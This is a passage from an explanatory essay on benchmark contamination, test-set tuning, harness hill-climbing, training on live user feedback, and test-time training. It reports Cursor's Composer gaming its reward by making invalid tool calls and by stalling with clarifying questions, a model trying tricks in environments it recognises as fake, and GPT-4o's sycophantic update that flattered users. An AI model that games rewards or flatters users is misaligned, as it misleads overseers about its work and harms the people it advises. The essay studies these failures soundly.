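which is low when the model finds the text predictable. If it gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. An investigator computes the loss on the test questions and on new questions of the same kind, and a much lower figure for the test suggests that the model has seen it.

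Qin and colleagues caution that low loss doesn't necessarily mean the model has memorised the test questions. They may be plainer than the new ones, or the model may have been trained on many questions with the same phrasing. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, say that a related method, based on how token probabilities vary within a text, fails when the training data contained the question in different words.

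Another approach is to write a new test to the old specification and see whether scores drop. GSM1k, from 2024, did this for GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. A drop is informative only if it is larger than chance would produce and the new questions are as hard as the old ones, a problem Recht and colleagues also faced when they rebuilt ImageNet. If a model is right 80% of the time, its scores on two sets of 1,000 questions will often differ by two points, and chance is an unlikely explanation only once the gap reaches about 3.5 points.

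Even a large and genuine drop in score on new questions can't show whether the model memorised the old ones or only practised a narrow version of the task. The same is true of drops on altered tasks, such as those in the coding benchmark MaxxBench.

A model can also train on test questions without its score dropping on new ones. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into halves and trained an open model called Olmo 3 on copies of one half. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. A freshly written MuSR would probably have shown the same gain, so comparing scores on the old and new versions would not have revealed the problem. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on exact copies of one half raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and by nine on the other. A comparison with fresh questions could detect the eight-point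 difference but not the nine points that carried over.

### Answers in public view

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding agents. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests taken from the project's own repair. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the Verified version, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

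OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tasks as one of two reasons. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Some tests required details that were not in the bug report. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

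The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software being repaired, had added the parameter in about version 4.1, as its public release notes record. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorised the original fix will pass a test that requires an unstated name, while a competent programmer will fail it.

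OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task. GPT-5 was given the real fix and up to 15 turns to vary its approach, and a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models reproduced fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini wrote out the corrected pattern for checking usernames, with the right line numbers. The published GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence. GPT-5.2 had already been told in the prompt that the software should not query its database when the username was missing, and its fix mainly added a check for a missing password.

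These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not publish a rate for each model or estimate how many points the exposure added to their scores. The Decoder pointed out a possible strategic motive for OpenAI, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better than they are. But OpenAI also caught its own model, and anyone can compare the fixes the models recited with the public originals.

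OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It later withdrew that recommendation too, because of broken tasks rather than contamination. A review of the 731 public tasks found that about 30% were broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

Tests built on public repairs are hard to protect. OpenAI suggests putting benchmark files behind passwords and marking them with canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the files and filter them out of training data. Neither step removes the repair and its release notes from the original project's public pages. Developers also have a good reason to train on those pages, even though they contain answers to test questions, because a programmer's assistant ought to know what changed in Django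 4.1.

### Paraphrases and synthetic copies

Close imitations of test questions are harder still to classify. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model must find the total. A developer could reword this problem, or have a language model write a new one about a cake that needs four cups of flour and half as much sugar. Training on the reworded problem would expose the model to the test answer, three. The cake problem has a different answer, six, but is solved the same way.

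Palavalli and colleagues define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. The definition covers paraphrases, answers without their questions, and alternative correct answers, such as a second summary of a book that the model must summarise in the test. It excludes practice on the same task with other items, and test questions without answers. Excluding unanswered questions made more sense when answers were expensive to obtain. A developer can now have a stronger model write the answers, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5 when they prepared their training copies.

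Spiesberger and colleagues use a wider definition, under which a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. The cake problem would probably count. An ordinary piece of code in Olmo 3's training data also counts, because it turns a list of lists into a single list and one of the MBPP problems requires exactly that. But this is a standard beginners' exercise that nearly every programmer has met. By this definition, every MBPP problem has a duplicate in the data they searched, but that reflects how ordinary the problems are as much as any leak.

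Whether a training item came from the test also doesn't determine how much it helps. Palavalli and colleagues trained copies of an older model, GPT-2 Large, on test items for summarising and question answering, and trained other copies on the same amount of similar material that was not in the test. All the copies then had normal training for the task. The similar material often helped as much as the test items did. Only training directly on the test as the last step gave a clear advantage. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and a larger model may remember more, but the result suggests that some of the improvement people attribute to leaked answers comes from practice.

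### How developers screen their data

Most developers screen training data for test items by matching text, which catches copies but not reworded versions. For GPT-3, for instance, OpenAI looked for any 13 consecutive words that also appeared in a test item.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often published screening methods miss duplicates of test problems. They converted Olmo 3's data and the test items into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and used a language model to judge whether the closest pairs were the same problem. They then ran the screening methods on the confirmed pairs. The 13-word rule removed 6.1% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and 0.1% of those for MBPP. The procedure Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%, respectively, and all the methods together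 removed 10.9% and 0.6%.

Screening can miss even exact copies. The same search found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had screened its data and was reporting ZebraLogic scores. The team has since corrected the mistake.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a more thorough check in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*. They compared 1,535 practice tasks they had created for a command-line agent with 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. After removing differences in capitalisation and punctuation, they found no shared runs of 13 or 14 tokens. They then ranked pairs by looser measures. One was the number of distinct five-token runs that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either, so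 identical texts score 1. The highest score for any pair was 0.006. On a measure of shared vocabulary, which also has a maximum of 1, the highest score was 0.083.

A language model read both descriptions in full for the closest pairs on each measure, 190 pairs in total. It checked for copies, light paraphrases, and tasks that differed only in their names, and flagged none.

This is good but incomplete evidence against copying. Even a thorough paraphrase usually keeps some distinctive words, which the check could pick up. But the reviewing model read only 190 of about five million possible pairs, and every measure used to select them depended on shared wording, so the check could have missed a task rebuilt in a new setting. Zou and colleagues also left reference answers and private scoring rules out of the comparison, so it would not detect hidden rules of the kind that Kimi K3.1 Pro recited.

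The check was not meant to rule out targeted training. Zou and colleagues built their practice tasks with the same five components as Terminal-Bench tasks, including a written instruction, a working environment and a private checking program. Their model improved by 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on these practice tasks.

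## How did training for the evaluation and for live use become normal practice?

Zou and colleagues could say openly in 2026 that they had modelled their practice tasks on Terminal-Bench, because by then many developers did something similar. This practice took most of a decade to become normal. At each step developers had a practical reason to bring training closer to the test: they lacked test labels, their models couldn't answer questions in the expected form, or they needed tasks that a computer could mark. Some then began training on their customers' reactions as well.

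### Public labels and practice questions

Researchers got used to tuning and reporting on the same examples partly because benchmark organisers tried to protect their tests. Like ImageNet's organisers, the organisers of GLUE (a set of language tasks that includes RTE, MRPC and CoLA) withheld the official test labels, so researchers who wanted to compute scores themselves used the validation set.

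Fregonara and colleagues trace the practice through the papers and code of well-known models. For BERT, a 2018 language model, Google's researchers searched through many settings on GLUE's validation set. On the smaller tasks, they also restarted training several times and kept the best run. This is ordinary validation-tuning as long as the final score comes from the hidden test. For RoBERTa, in 2019, Facebook's researchers kept the saved version that did best on the validation set and reported its score on that same set. The published code for three later image models, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels results on ImageNet's validation images as "test" results.

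Developers of language models next began to adapt the pretraining data, the huge collection of text on which a model first learns to predict the next token. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that technical reports began in late 2023 to describe pretraining choices that prepared models for benchmark tasks. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses. Stability AI rewrote some of the pretraining data for StableLM 2 to look more like question answering.

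Google and Meta used benchmarks less directly. They chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing how trial models scored on benchmarks. If a developer later reports scores on the same benchmarks, the mixture is another setting it chose using test scores.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat all this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, because predicting the next token is different from answering a question. A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to an exam question by writing another exam question. Teaching it to answer raises its benchmark scores and also makes it more useful to anyone who wants an answer.

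### Graders that can also train

Reinforcement learning (RL) then let developers train models on almost any task that a computer can mark. OpenAI used it to train o1, released in late 2024, on mathematics and programming problems, and other companies soon adopted the method. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that supply them with RL environments. In a typical environment, the model can run code or click buttons, and it makes many attempts at each task.

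A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares these attempts with each other. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the attempts have mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s_r$, the algorithm weights that attempt by

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}.$$

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a task and two succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each success gets a weight of about 5.6 and each failure about −0.2, so training strongly reinforces what the model did in the two successful attempts. If all 64 attempts fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

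A good benchmark for agents needs the same things: clear tasks, an automatic grader, and a difficulty at which current models sometimes succeed. One of the environments that Barber and Denain describe closely resembles a task in SWE-bench Verified. Prime Intellect offers bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Developers can also produce such tasks in bulk. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had an agent remove a feature from a working program, then trained its coding model, Composer 2.5, to rebuild the feature, with the program's own tests as the grader. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for this model as for the previous one.

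The same environment can train a model or test it, but buyers mostly want training. An employee of one start-up said it received 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for benchmarking. Interviewees said a task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Much of this money pays for imitations of workplace tools such as Excel or Slack, in which a model practises office tasks, rather than for copies of benchmarks. The sellers often don't know how a laboratory uses what it buys, so outsiders can't tell how much of the training imitates published tests.

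### Doubts from inside the field

Andrej Karpathy (2025), a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that he had lost trust in benchmarks because of this overlap between benchmarks and environments. He pointed out that benchmarks are almost by construction tasks that can be checked automatically, so developers can train for them with reinforcement learning or generate similar examples and train on those. He wrote that teams inevitably build environments close to the small areas that benchmarks cover, and that models then become unusually good in those areas. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he added. He was describing targeted training, although the phrase literally refers to contamination. He gave no measurements, and in the same review he called language models extremely useful.

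Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, had raised a related puzzle a few weeks earlier in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said models did very well on hard evaluations, yet their economic impact lagged far behind. He described asking a model to fix a bug, only for it to introduce a second one. When told about the second bug, the model brought back the first.

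Sutskever offered two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused, or the choice of training tasks might be at fault. In pretraining, developers use nearly all the text they can get, but in reinforcement learning they must decide which environments to build. He thought that researchers who want good results on release day take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to. If models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness. Patel remarked that the researchers, rather than the models, might then be the ones reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended work).

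Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first.

The comparison doesn't show that practice is harmful. The heavily trained student may be just as good an engineer as before, but the competition result is weaker evidence of that student's wider talent, because practice explains more of it. Sutskever said the other student had an "it" factor before the 100 hours began. His account of the laboratories was also partly hearsay, and he presented it as a possible explanation for the gap. Patel thought the gap could be closed either by building a wider range of environments or by finding a method that learns more general skills from each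 one. Barber and Denain describe growing demand for office tasks, which suggests that companies are at least trying a wider range.

### Tuning the harness on Terminal-Bench

Companies can also tune for a benchmark without training a model, by improving the harness, which is the program around the model. They run the agent, read the records of its failures, change the harness, and run it again. Programmers call this hill climbing. The gains can be large. In *Terminal-Bench 2.0* results collected in *Meta-Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in one harness and 81.8% in another.

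Researchers who automate this search often still follow the old rule. *HarnessFlow* (2026) chooses a harness on a validation set and reports its score on a separate test set. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models can improve harnesses, also keeps its validation and test tasks separate.

On Terminal-Bench, many developers use the same tasks to develop a harness and to score it. The Meta-Harness team searched for a harness on all 89 tasks of version 2.0, reported its score on the same tasks, and called this "standard practice". They argued that the benchmark was too small and too expensive to split without weakening the search. They also checked the resulting code for text copied from particular tasks. Their harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from. That lead is between one and two tasks and could easily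 be due to luck in the selection.

*Turbo Harness* (2026) split the benchmark by reserving 44 tasks of version 2.1 for testing, but testing on fewer tasks makes the score less precise. For an agent that solves 80% of such tasks, the standard error is about 4 percentage points with 89 tasks and 6 with 44.

*Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* describes in detail how Cline tuned its coding agent on the full set of tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The agent works with many different models, and this run used Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) had fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks for version 2.1. Kimi K3 first solved 69 tasks, or 77.5%, in Cline's standard harness. An engineer then gave GPT-5.6 Sol a single prompt, and it spent 17 hours diagnosing the failures and changing the harness. The table shows the changes that turned failures into passes when the agent reran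 the affected tasks.

| Cause of failure | Change to the harness | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The company serving the model refused requests because of a rate limit | Retry more often, with growing pauses | 5 |
| A loop detector stopped agents that were waiting for long jobs | Check whether the output is still changing | 2 |
| Text such as "@a" in the instructions made the program exit before it called the model | Keep the program running during the file search | 1 |
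| The agent shut itself down with a command meant for other programs | Advise the model to stop programs by their process numbers | 2 |

With all the changes in place, Kimi K3 solved 77 of the 89 tasks in one full run and 79 in the next. Cline reported the second result, 88.8%. This is test-set tuning, because the reported score comes from the same tasks used for the tuning. Cline gave no result on any other tasks.

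The tuning was much milder than training on answers. Cline had forbidden the agent to edit the graders, detect task names or extend time limits, and an engineer reviewed the code before adopting it. Every fault in the table could also affect a paying customer, so the changes probably improved the product. But the 88.8% is a doubtful guide to performance on new tasks, which might expose other faults.

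The score is also noisy. In Cline's *Open-sourcing evals for open-weight agents*, five runs of another model in an unchanged harness ranged from 43.8% to 56.2%, a difference of 11 tasks. The official leaderboard's instructions call for five attempts at each task, and Terminal-Bench lists a margin of error beside each result. Cline compared its single run with the 88.3% that Moonshot had reported for Kimi K3, but the gap of half a percentage point is less than half a task. The ten-task improvement over the first run is more convincing, because Cline could identify a specific fault behind each recovered task.

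Random variation between runs also makes it hard to tell which changes help. When Cline cut the middle out of long tool outputs, MiniMax M2.7's score rose by nine points and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell by 4.5. Cline attributed this to differences in how the models read long texts. But Flash's score had varied by ten points between identical runs, so its fall could be due to chance. Cline usually fixes the failing tasks, reruns them, and then runs all 89 tasks to check that nothing else has broken. It also advises developers to keep a private set of problems.

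### Training on what users do

Even a well-tuned score measures performance on simulated work, and Cursor has tried to make the simulation closer to real use. It trains Composer in the same harness that customers use, on simulated computers that resemble theirs. One reason, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano explained in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, is that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks there that it wouldn't use in the product.

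Customers are harder to simulate than computers. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its model on real customers' responses instead. The company releases a version of the model, and the editor records how people respond to its work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and adjusts the model. It then runs its own tests on the new version to catch serious faults before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so customers may use several versions in one day.

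Speed matters because the feedback applies to the version that produced it. If Cursor trained a new version on reactions to a much older one, it might be correcting habits the model no longer has. Jackson and colleagues say this would also raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor had first used the method on Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. The programmer either accepts or ignores each suggestion, which gives a simple training signal. Cursor reported that the retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), and the drop was mostly in suggestions that people did not want.

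Cursor ran an A/B test for Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues gave no margins of error or numbers of users. The gains are modest, but Cursor measured them on people's own work, so we don't have to assume that a benchmark resembles that work.

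Composer also learned two shortcuts. One was to make an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding any example with such a call, so Composer avoided the penalty for failing. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a model with probability $p$ of success has an expected reward of $2p-1$ from a real attempt and zero from a discarded one, so an invalid call has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below one half. Composer stopped doing this after Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures.

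The other shortcut was harder to distinguish from good behaviour, because a programmer's assistant should sometimes ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking such questions, which it could keep doing without penalty. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and will complain. Their argument depends on the reward matching what users want, and in both cases Cursor had to fix the reward before it did.

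### When users liked the wrong model

OpenAI had already released a model that users' approval had helped to make worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, with answers aimed at pleasing people at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began fully restoring the old version the next day.

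The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A useful signal can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Training on the primary reward alone would favour the honest answer. If the developer adds approval with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer totals 0.95 and the flattering one 0.97, so training favours the flattering answer.

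The update looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on approval and then checked the result partly by approval, so the check was likely to favour the same fault. More test users would not have solved this problem. The A/B test already used fresh reactions, so the company hadn't simply overfitted to an old sample. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Cursor has an advantage here because an edit that stays in a program has usually survived some later use, whereas a thumbs-up may record only how an answer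 felt at the time.

OpenAI kept training on feedback, but promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. Live feedback also shapes the tests. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes an outer loop in which developers learn what to measure from user feedback and A/B tests, and an inner loop in which they train the model on tasks built to match.

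### How far acceptance goes

Developers now widely accept training on the kinds of tasks in a benchmark, and many openly tune on its scores, but they still condemn training on its answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who defend much of the new practice, write that all researchers can agree to keep test data out of training. The Meta-Harness team followed the same rule. They let test scores guide every step, but checked the harness for copied task text to keep solutions out of it.

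Critics object to much of what lies between. Heiner argues that optimising for a benchmark may at first improve both the score and people's opinion of the model, but that the score then keeps rising while opinion stalls and falls. One of his examples is a model that answers "What time is it?" with bold text, emoji and a list of options, a style that wins votes on a popular leaderboard. The example illustrates his argument but doesn't measure the effect, and Heiner works for Surge, a company that sells human evaluation and training data. But something similar happened with the GPT-4o update, which tested well but made the model worse.

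Other critics object mainly to how unevenly companies apply and report the tuning. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that a company may search for the best configuration of its new model and compare the result with rivals' scores that are older or came from less careful tuning. On AutomationBench, a test of office tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's launch table and 50.3% in Meta's.

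## When is it right to optimise for the conditions of use, and when is it not?

Optimising for the conditions of use is right when the developer knows which cases the model will be used on, expects them to stay much the same, and can accept poor results on everything else. If a test stands in for conditions that nobody can list in advance, it is wrong to optimise for that test, because it will then no longer contain anything unfamiliar to the model.

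### Accuracy on the cases that turn up

A customer wants a model that does well on the customer's own cases. If case $x$ makes up a share $p(x)$ of the work, and the model gets it right with probability $a(x)$, the model's expected accuracy in use is

$$A=\sum_x p(x)\,a(x).$$

A case that never turns up has $p(x)=0$, so it adds nothing. A developer who improves the model on such cases but weakens it on common ones makes it worse for this customer. Cursor applies this idea when it trains on its own customers' responses.

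Suppose a factory needs a camera system to identify parts on a conveyor belt, and a vendor offers two models. The vendor tuned model A on the factory's 40 current parts. It identifies those correctly 99% of the time, but new parts only 60% of the time. The vendor trained model B on a much wider range of parts, and its figures are 92% and 85%. If new parts make up a share $q$ of the work, the two accuracies are

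$$A(q)=0.99(1-q)+0.60q=0.99-0.39q,$$
$$B(q)=0.92(1-q)+0.85q=0.92-0.07q.$$

They are equal when $0.32q=0.07$, or $q\approx0.22$, so Model A is the better purchase if new parts make up less than about 22% of the work.

| Share of new parts | Model A | Model B | A for known parts, B for new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.1% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 90.6% | 96.2% |
| 30% | 87.3% | 89.9% | 94.8% |
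| 40% | 83.4% | 89.2% | 93.4% |

However, $q$ can change after the purchase. If new parts are 5% of the work today and their share grows by five points a year, the factory is right to buy A now but will have the worse system in the fourth year. Each extra point of new parts lowers A's accuracy by 0.39 points and B's by only 0.07. The original acceptance test would not reveal this decline, because A would still score 99% on the 40 old parts. The factory has to track $q$ to notice the change, or retrain A on each new part when it arrives.

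Using both models is a better option, as the last column of the table shows. This works if the factory can tell new parts from old ones, for example by a code on the tray. Without a code, the system has to recognise unfamiliar parts, and it may misidentify a new bracket as an old one with high confidence. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, discuss the medical version of this idea, selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases it is suited to and leaves the rest to a clinician.

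Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a mistake on a new part does ten times as much harm as one on a known part, because a robot may then fit the wrong brake. The two models' expected harm is equal when $0.07(1-q)=10\times0.25q$, so B is the better choice when new parts exceed 2.7% of the work.

A sample of past work may not contain the cases where mistakes do the most harm. If a dangerous case turns up once in 1,000 items, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing it, and a developer who tunes on that sample then has no reason to prepare for it. This is a serious objection to tuning on records of past use. It is a weaker objection to targeting the conditions of use, because once someone has thought of the dangerous cases, a developer can add them deliberately and weight them by the harm they could do.

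### Solving only the problem at hand

Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, gave a more general reason for specialising. He argued that one should not solve a problem by first solving a harder, more general one, a principle that Cherkassky (2007) calls "Keep-It-Direct" and dates to 1995. Many different rules can fit limited data, so one rule for every possible case is harder to infer from them than a few particular answers.

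Transduction predicts the answers for particular cases directly, while induction, the usual approach, first finds a general rule and then applies it. Chapelle, Vapnik and Weston built an algorithm that predicts values only at a given set of test points, and showed that this can be more accurate than induction.

For example, suppose the true relationship is $y=x^2$, the training data cover the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the learner can only fit straight lines. The least-squares line fitted to all eleven points predicts 20 at $x=3.5$, where the true value is 12.25. If 3.5 is the only point that matters, the learner can instead fit a line to the four nearest examples, which predicts 13.5. That line predicts 52 at $x=9$, where the true value is 81, but here that error doesn't matter.

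It is less clear how far this advantage extends. In the lecture notes *Advanced Machine Learning*, Mohri says that transduction seems easier, then asks whether a learner can provably benefit from it. A standard proof that a model's error on a sample will be close to its error on the population offers some support. It first bounds the difference between the model's errors on two samples, which is the transductive problem, and then derives the general result from that bound. The general guarantee is therefore no tighter than the transductive one, although a tighter guarantee does not necessarily mean better predictions.

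People also can't use Vapnik's principle to work out which problem they have. A factory that will receive unknown parts next year needs a general rule, not just answers for today's 40 parts. The principle doesn't justify training on test answers either, since a transductive learner sees only the test questions in advance.

Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, argue that even large models trained on vast amounts of data are too small to represent everything accurately at once. Because concepts share space inside the model, they argue, a brief round of training on examples similar to the test case lets it represent the relevant concepts accurately while temporarily neglecting others. For each ImageNet test picture, they found the 50 most similar training pictures and fitted a new classifier to those alone. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 72.6%, using only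 data the general classifier had already seen. The gain was small, and across their image and language experiments such gains shrank as the models grew.

### Training on each case before answering it

Hübotter and colleagues used test-time training, in which a system adjusts the model to each test case before answering it. *Maybe we should train on our test set?* (2024), a blog post from OPIG, a protein informatics group at Oxford, explains the 2020 version by Sun and colleagues. Their system rotated a test picture, trained the model to predict the angle, and then had it identify what the picture showed. Learning the angle requires no label, but it can help the model adapt to an unfamiliar kind of picture, such as a blurred one. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how others later extended the method to language, video and robot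 control.

The best-known results came from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles about coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own hidden rule, demonstrated by two to seven pairs of grids that show the rule's effect, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, turned these demonstrations into practice questions. They hid each demonstration in turn and had the model predict it from the others. By also flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids, they made up to 250 questions per puzzle, which they used to train a small, separate set of extra weights for each puzzle. They then had the model answer the real question in several rotated or flipped forms and chose the final answer by a vote among the results.

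On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 18.3% to 47.1%, a gain that includes the effect of voting. Applying the procedure to another team's model gave 53.0%, and adding a system that solves puzzles by writing programs gave 61.9%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. These were striking results in 2024, though Akyürek and colleagues' comparison lists OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%.

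The combined system scored only 47.5% on ARC's hidden puzzles. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that those puzzles differ more from the training material than the public ones do. They also acknowledge that they tuned settings such as the learning rate on 80 of the public puzzles, and that the underlying model might have seen public puzzles during pretraining. Either could have inflated the public score. Training on each puzzle is less likely to have inflated it, because that training also works on hidden puzzles. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports that it roughly tripled accuracy on ARC's private set.

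According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the team MindsAI pretrained its model on the whole public evaluation set and then trained it further on each private puzzle. Pretraining on the public set would make a score on that set meaningless, but it is ordinary preparation for the private set. The further training uses only what every solver receives with the puzzle, so the private score is still fair.

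This score measures how well a system can learn a new rule from a few examples in the time allowed. It is a poor guide to how the same model performs with its weights frozen, or on tasks that come without demonstrations. Adaptation can also lower accuracy on some tasks. Akyürek and colleagues trained on ten solved examples per task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult language tasks, and raised average accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. But on one task, evaluating logical expressions, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

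The meaning of a test score changes again if the system trains on many test cases together. On BIG-Bench Hard, a single set of extra weights trained on the examples from all 27 tasks did better than a separate set for each task. A related method, TTRL, trains on all the questions in a test and treats the model's most common answer to each as correct. Neither method uses the answers to the test questions, but both need the whole test before answering the first question, so a customer whose questions arrive one at a time would get a different system from the one tested.

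### When the list of cases is complete

If a factory used 40 parts and would never use another, model A would be the right choice however weak its general ability. Those 40 would be all the parts it ever had to handle, so it could not fail on an unseen one. This is the strongest case for tuning on the test, but few lists are as complete as they look. Forty parts under five levels of light, at eight angles and in three states of wear make 4,800 combinations, and a test with one clean photograph of each part covers only 40 of them.

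In some research, a model will be used on only one problem. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a single open problem, using the model's own attempts as training data. They argue that training normally has to cover every possible future, although only one will happen, so it makes sense to wait and train for that one. Their method, TTT-Discover, made 25,600 attempts per problem at a cost of about $500.

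Because they needed only one excellent solution, they replaced the usual goal of a high average reward with

$$J_\beta=\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big],$$

where $R$ is the reward for an attempt. The larger $\beta$ is, the more the best attempts count. Take one model that always earns 0.8, and another that earns 0.5 on 99 attempts in 100 and 1.0 on the other. The first has much the higher average, but with $\beta=30$ it scores 24 and the second about 25.4. For a product that thousands of people use, the second model would be a bad choice. For a search that can throw away 99 failures, it is the better one.

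One of the problems was a question Paul Erdős posed in 1955 about how evenly two sets of numbers can overlap. TTT-Discover lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876 by constructing a particular function, and anyone can check the bound by calculation. The problem had no answer key that could leak. The bound is both the score and the result, and no one needs the model afterwards.

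The case is less clear when the solution is a program that people will run again. TTT-Discover also wrote code for a calculation used in protein-structure prediction. The code took 1,161 microseconds on Nvidia's H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. The same number of attempts without training produced nothing faster than 5,390 microseconds. The researchers timed the code only on the H100 during training, but the gain carried over to three other chips, where the code also beat the best human entries. But the competition's organisers noted that the code stores some values at low precision. The rules allow this, but it could make larger computations unstable.

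Yuksekgonul and colleagues are similarly careful about a program that cleans up noisy measurements of gene activity. They developed it on one data set and tested it on two others, where it raised the benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71 and 0.73, but they warn that a good score doesn't guarantee biologically valid results. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the computation such searches need by training only a small model that suggests changes. In its packing puzzle, the search still scores each program on the benchmark's own instances, so someone who wants to pack other shapes would have to test the program on those shapes.

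### Hospitals

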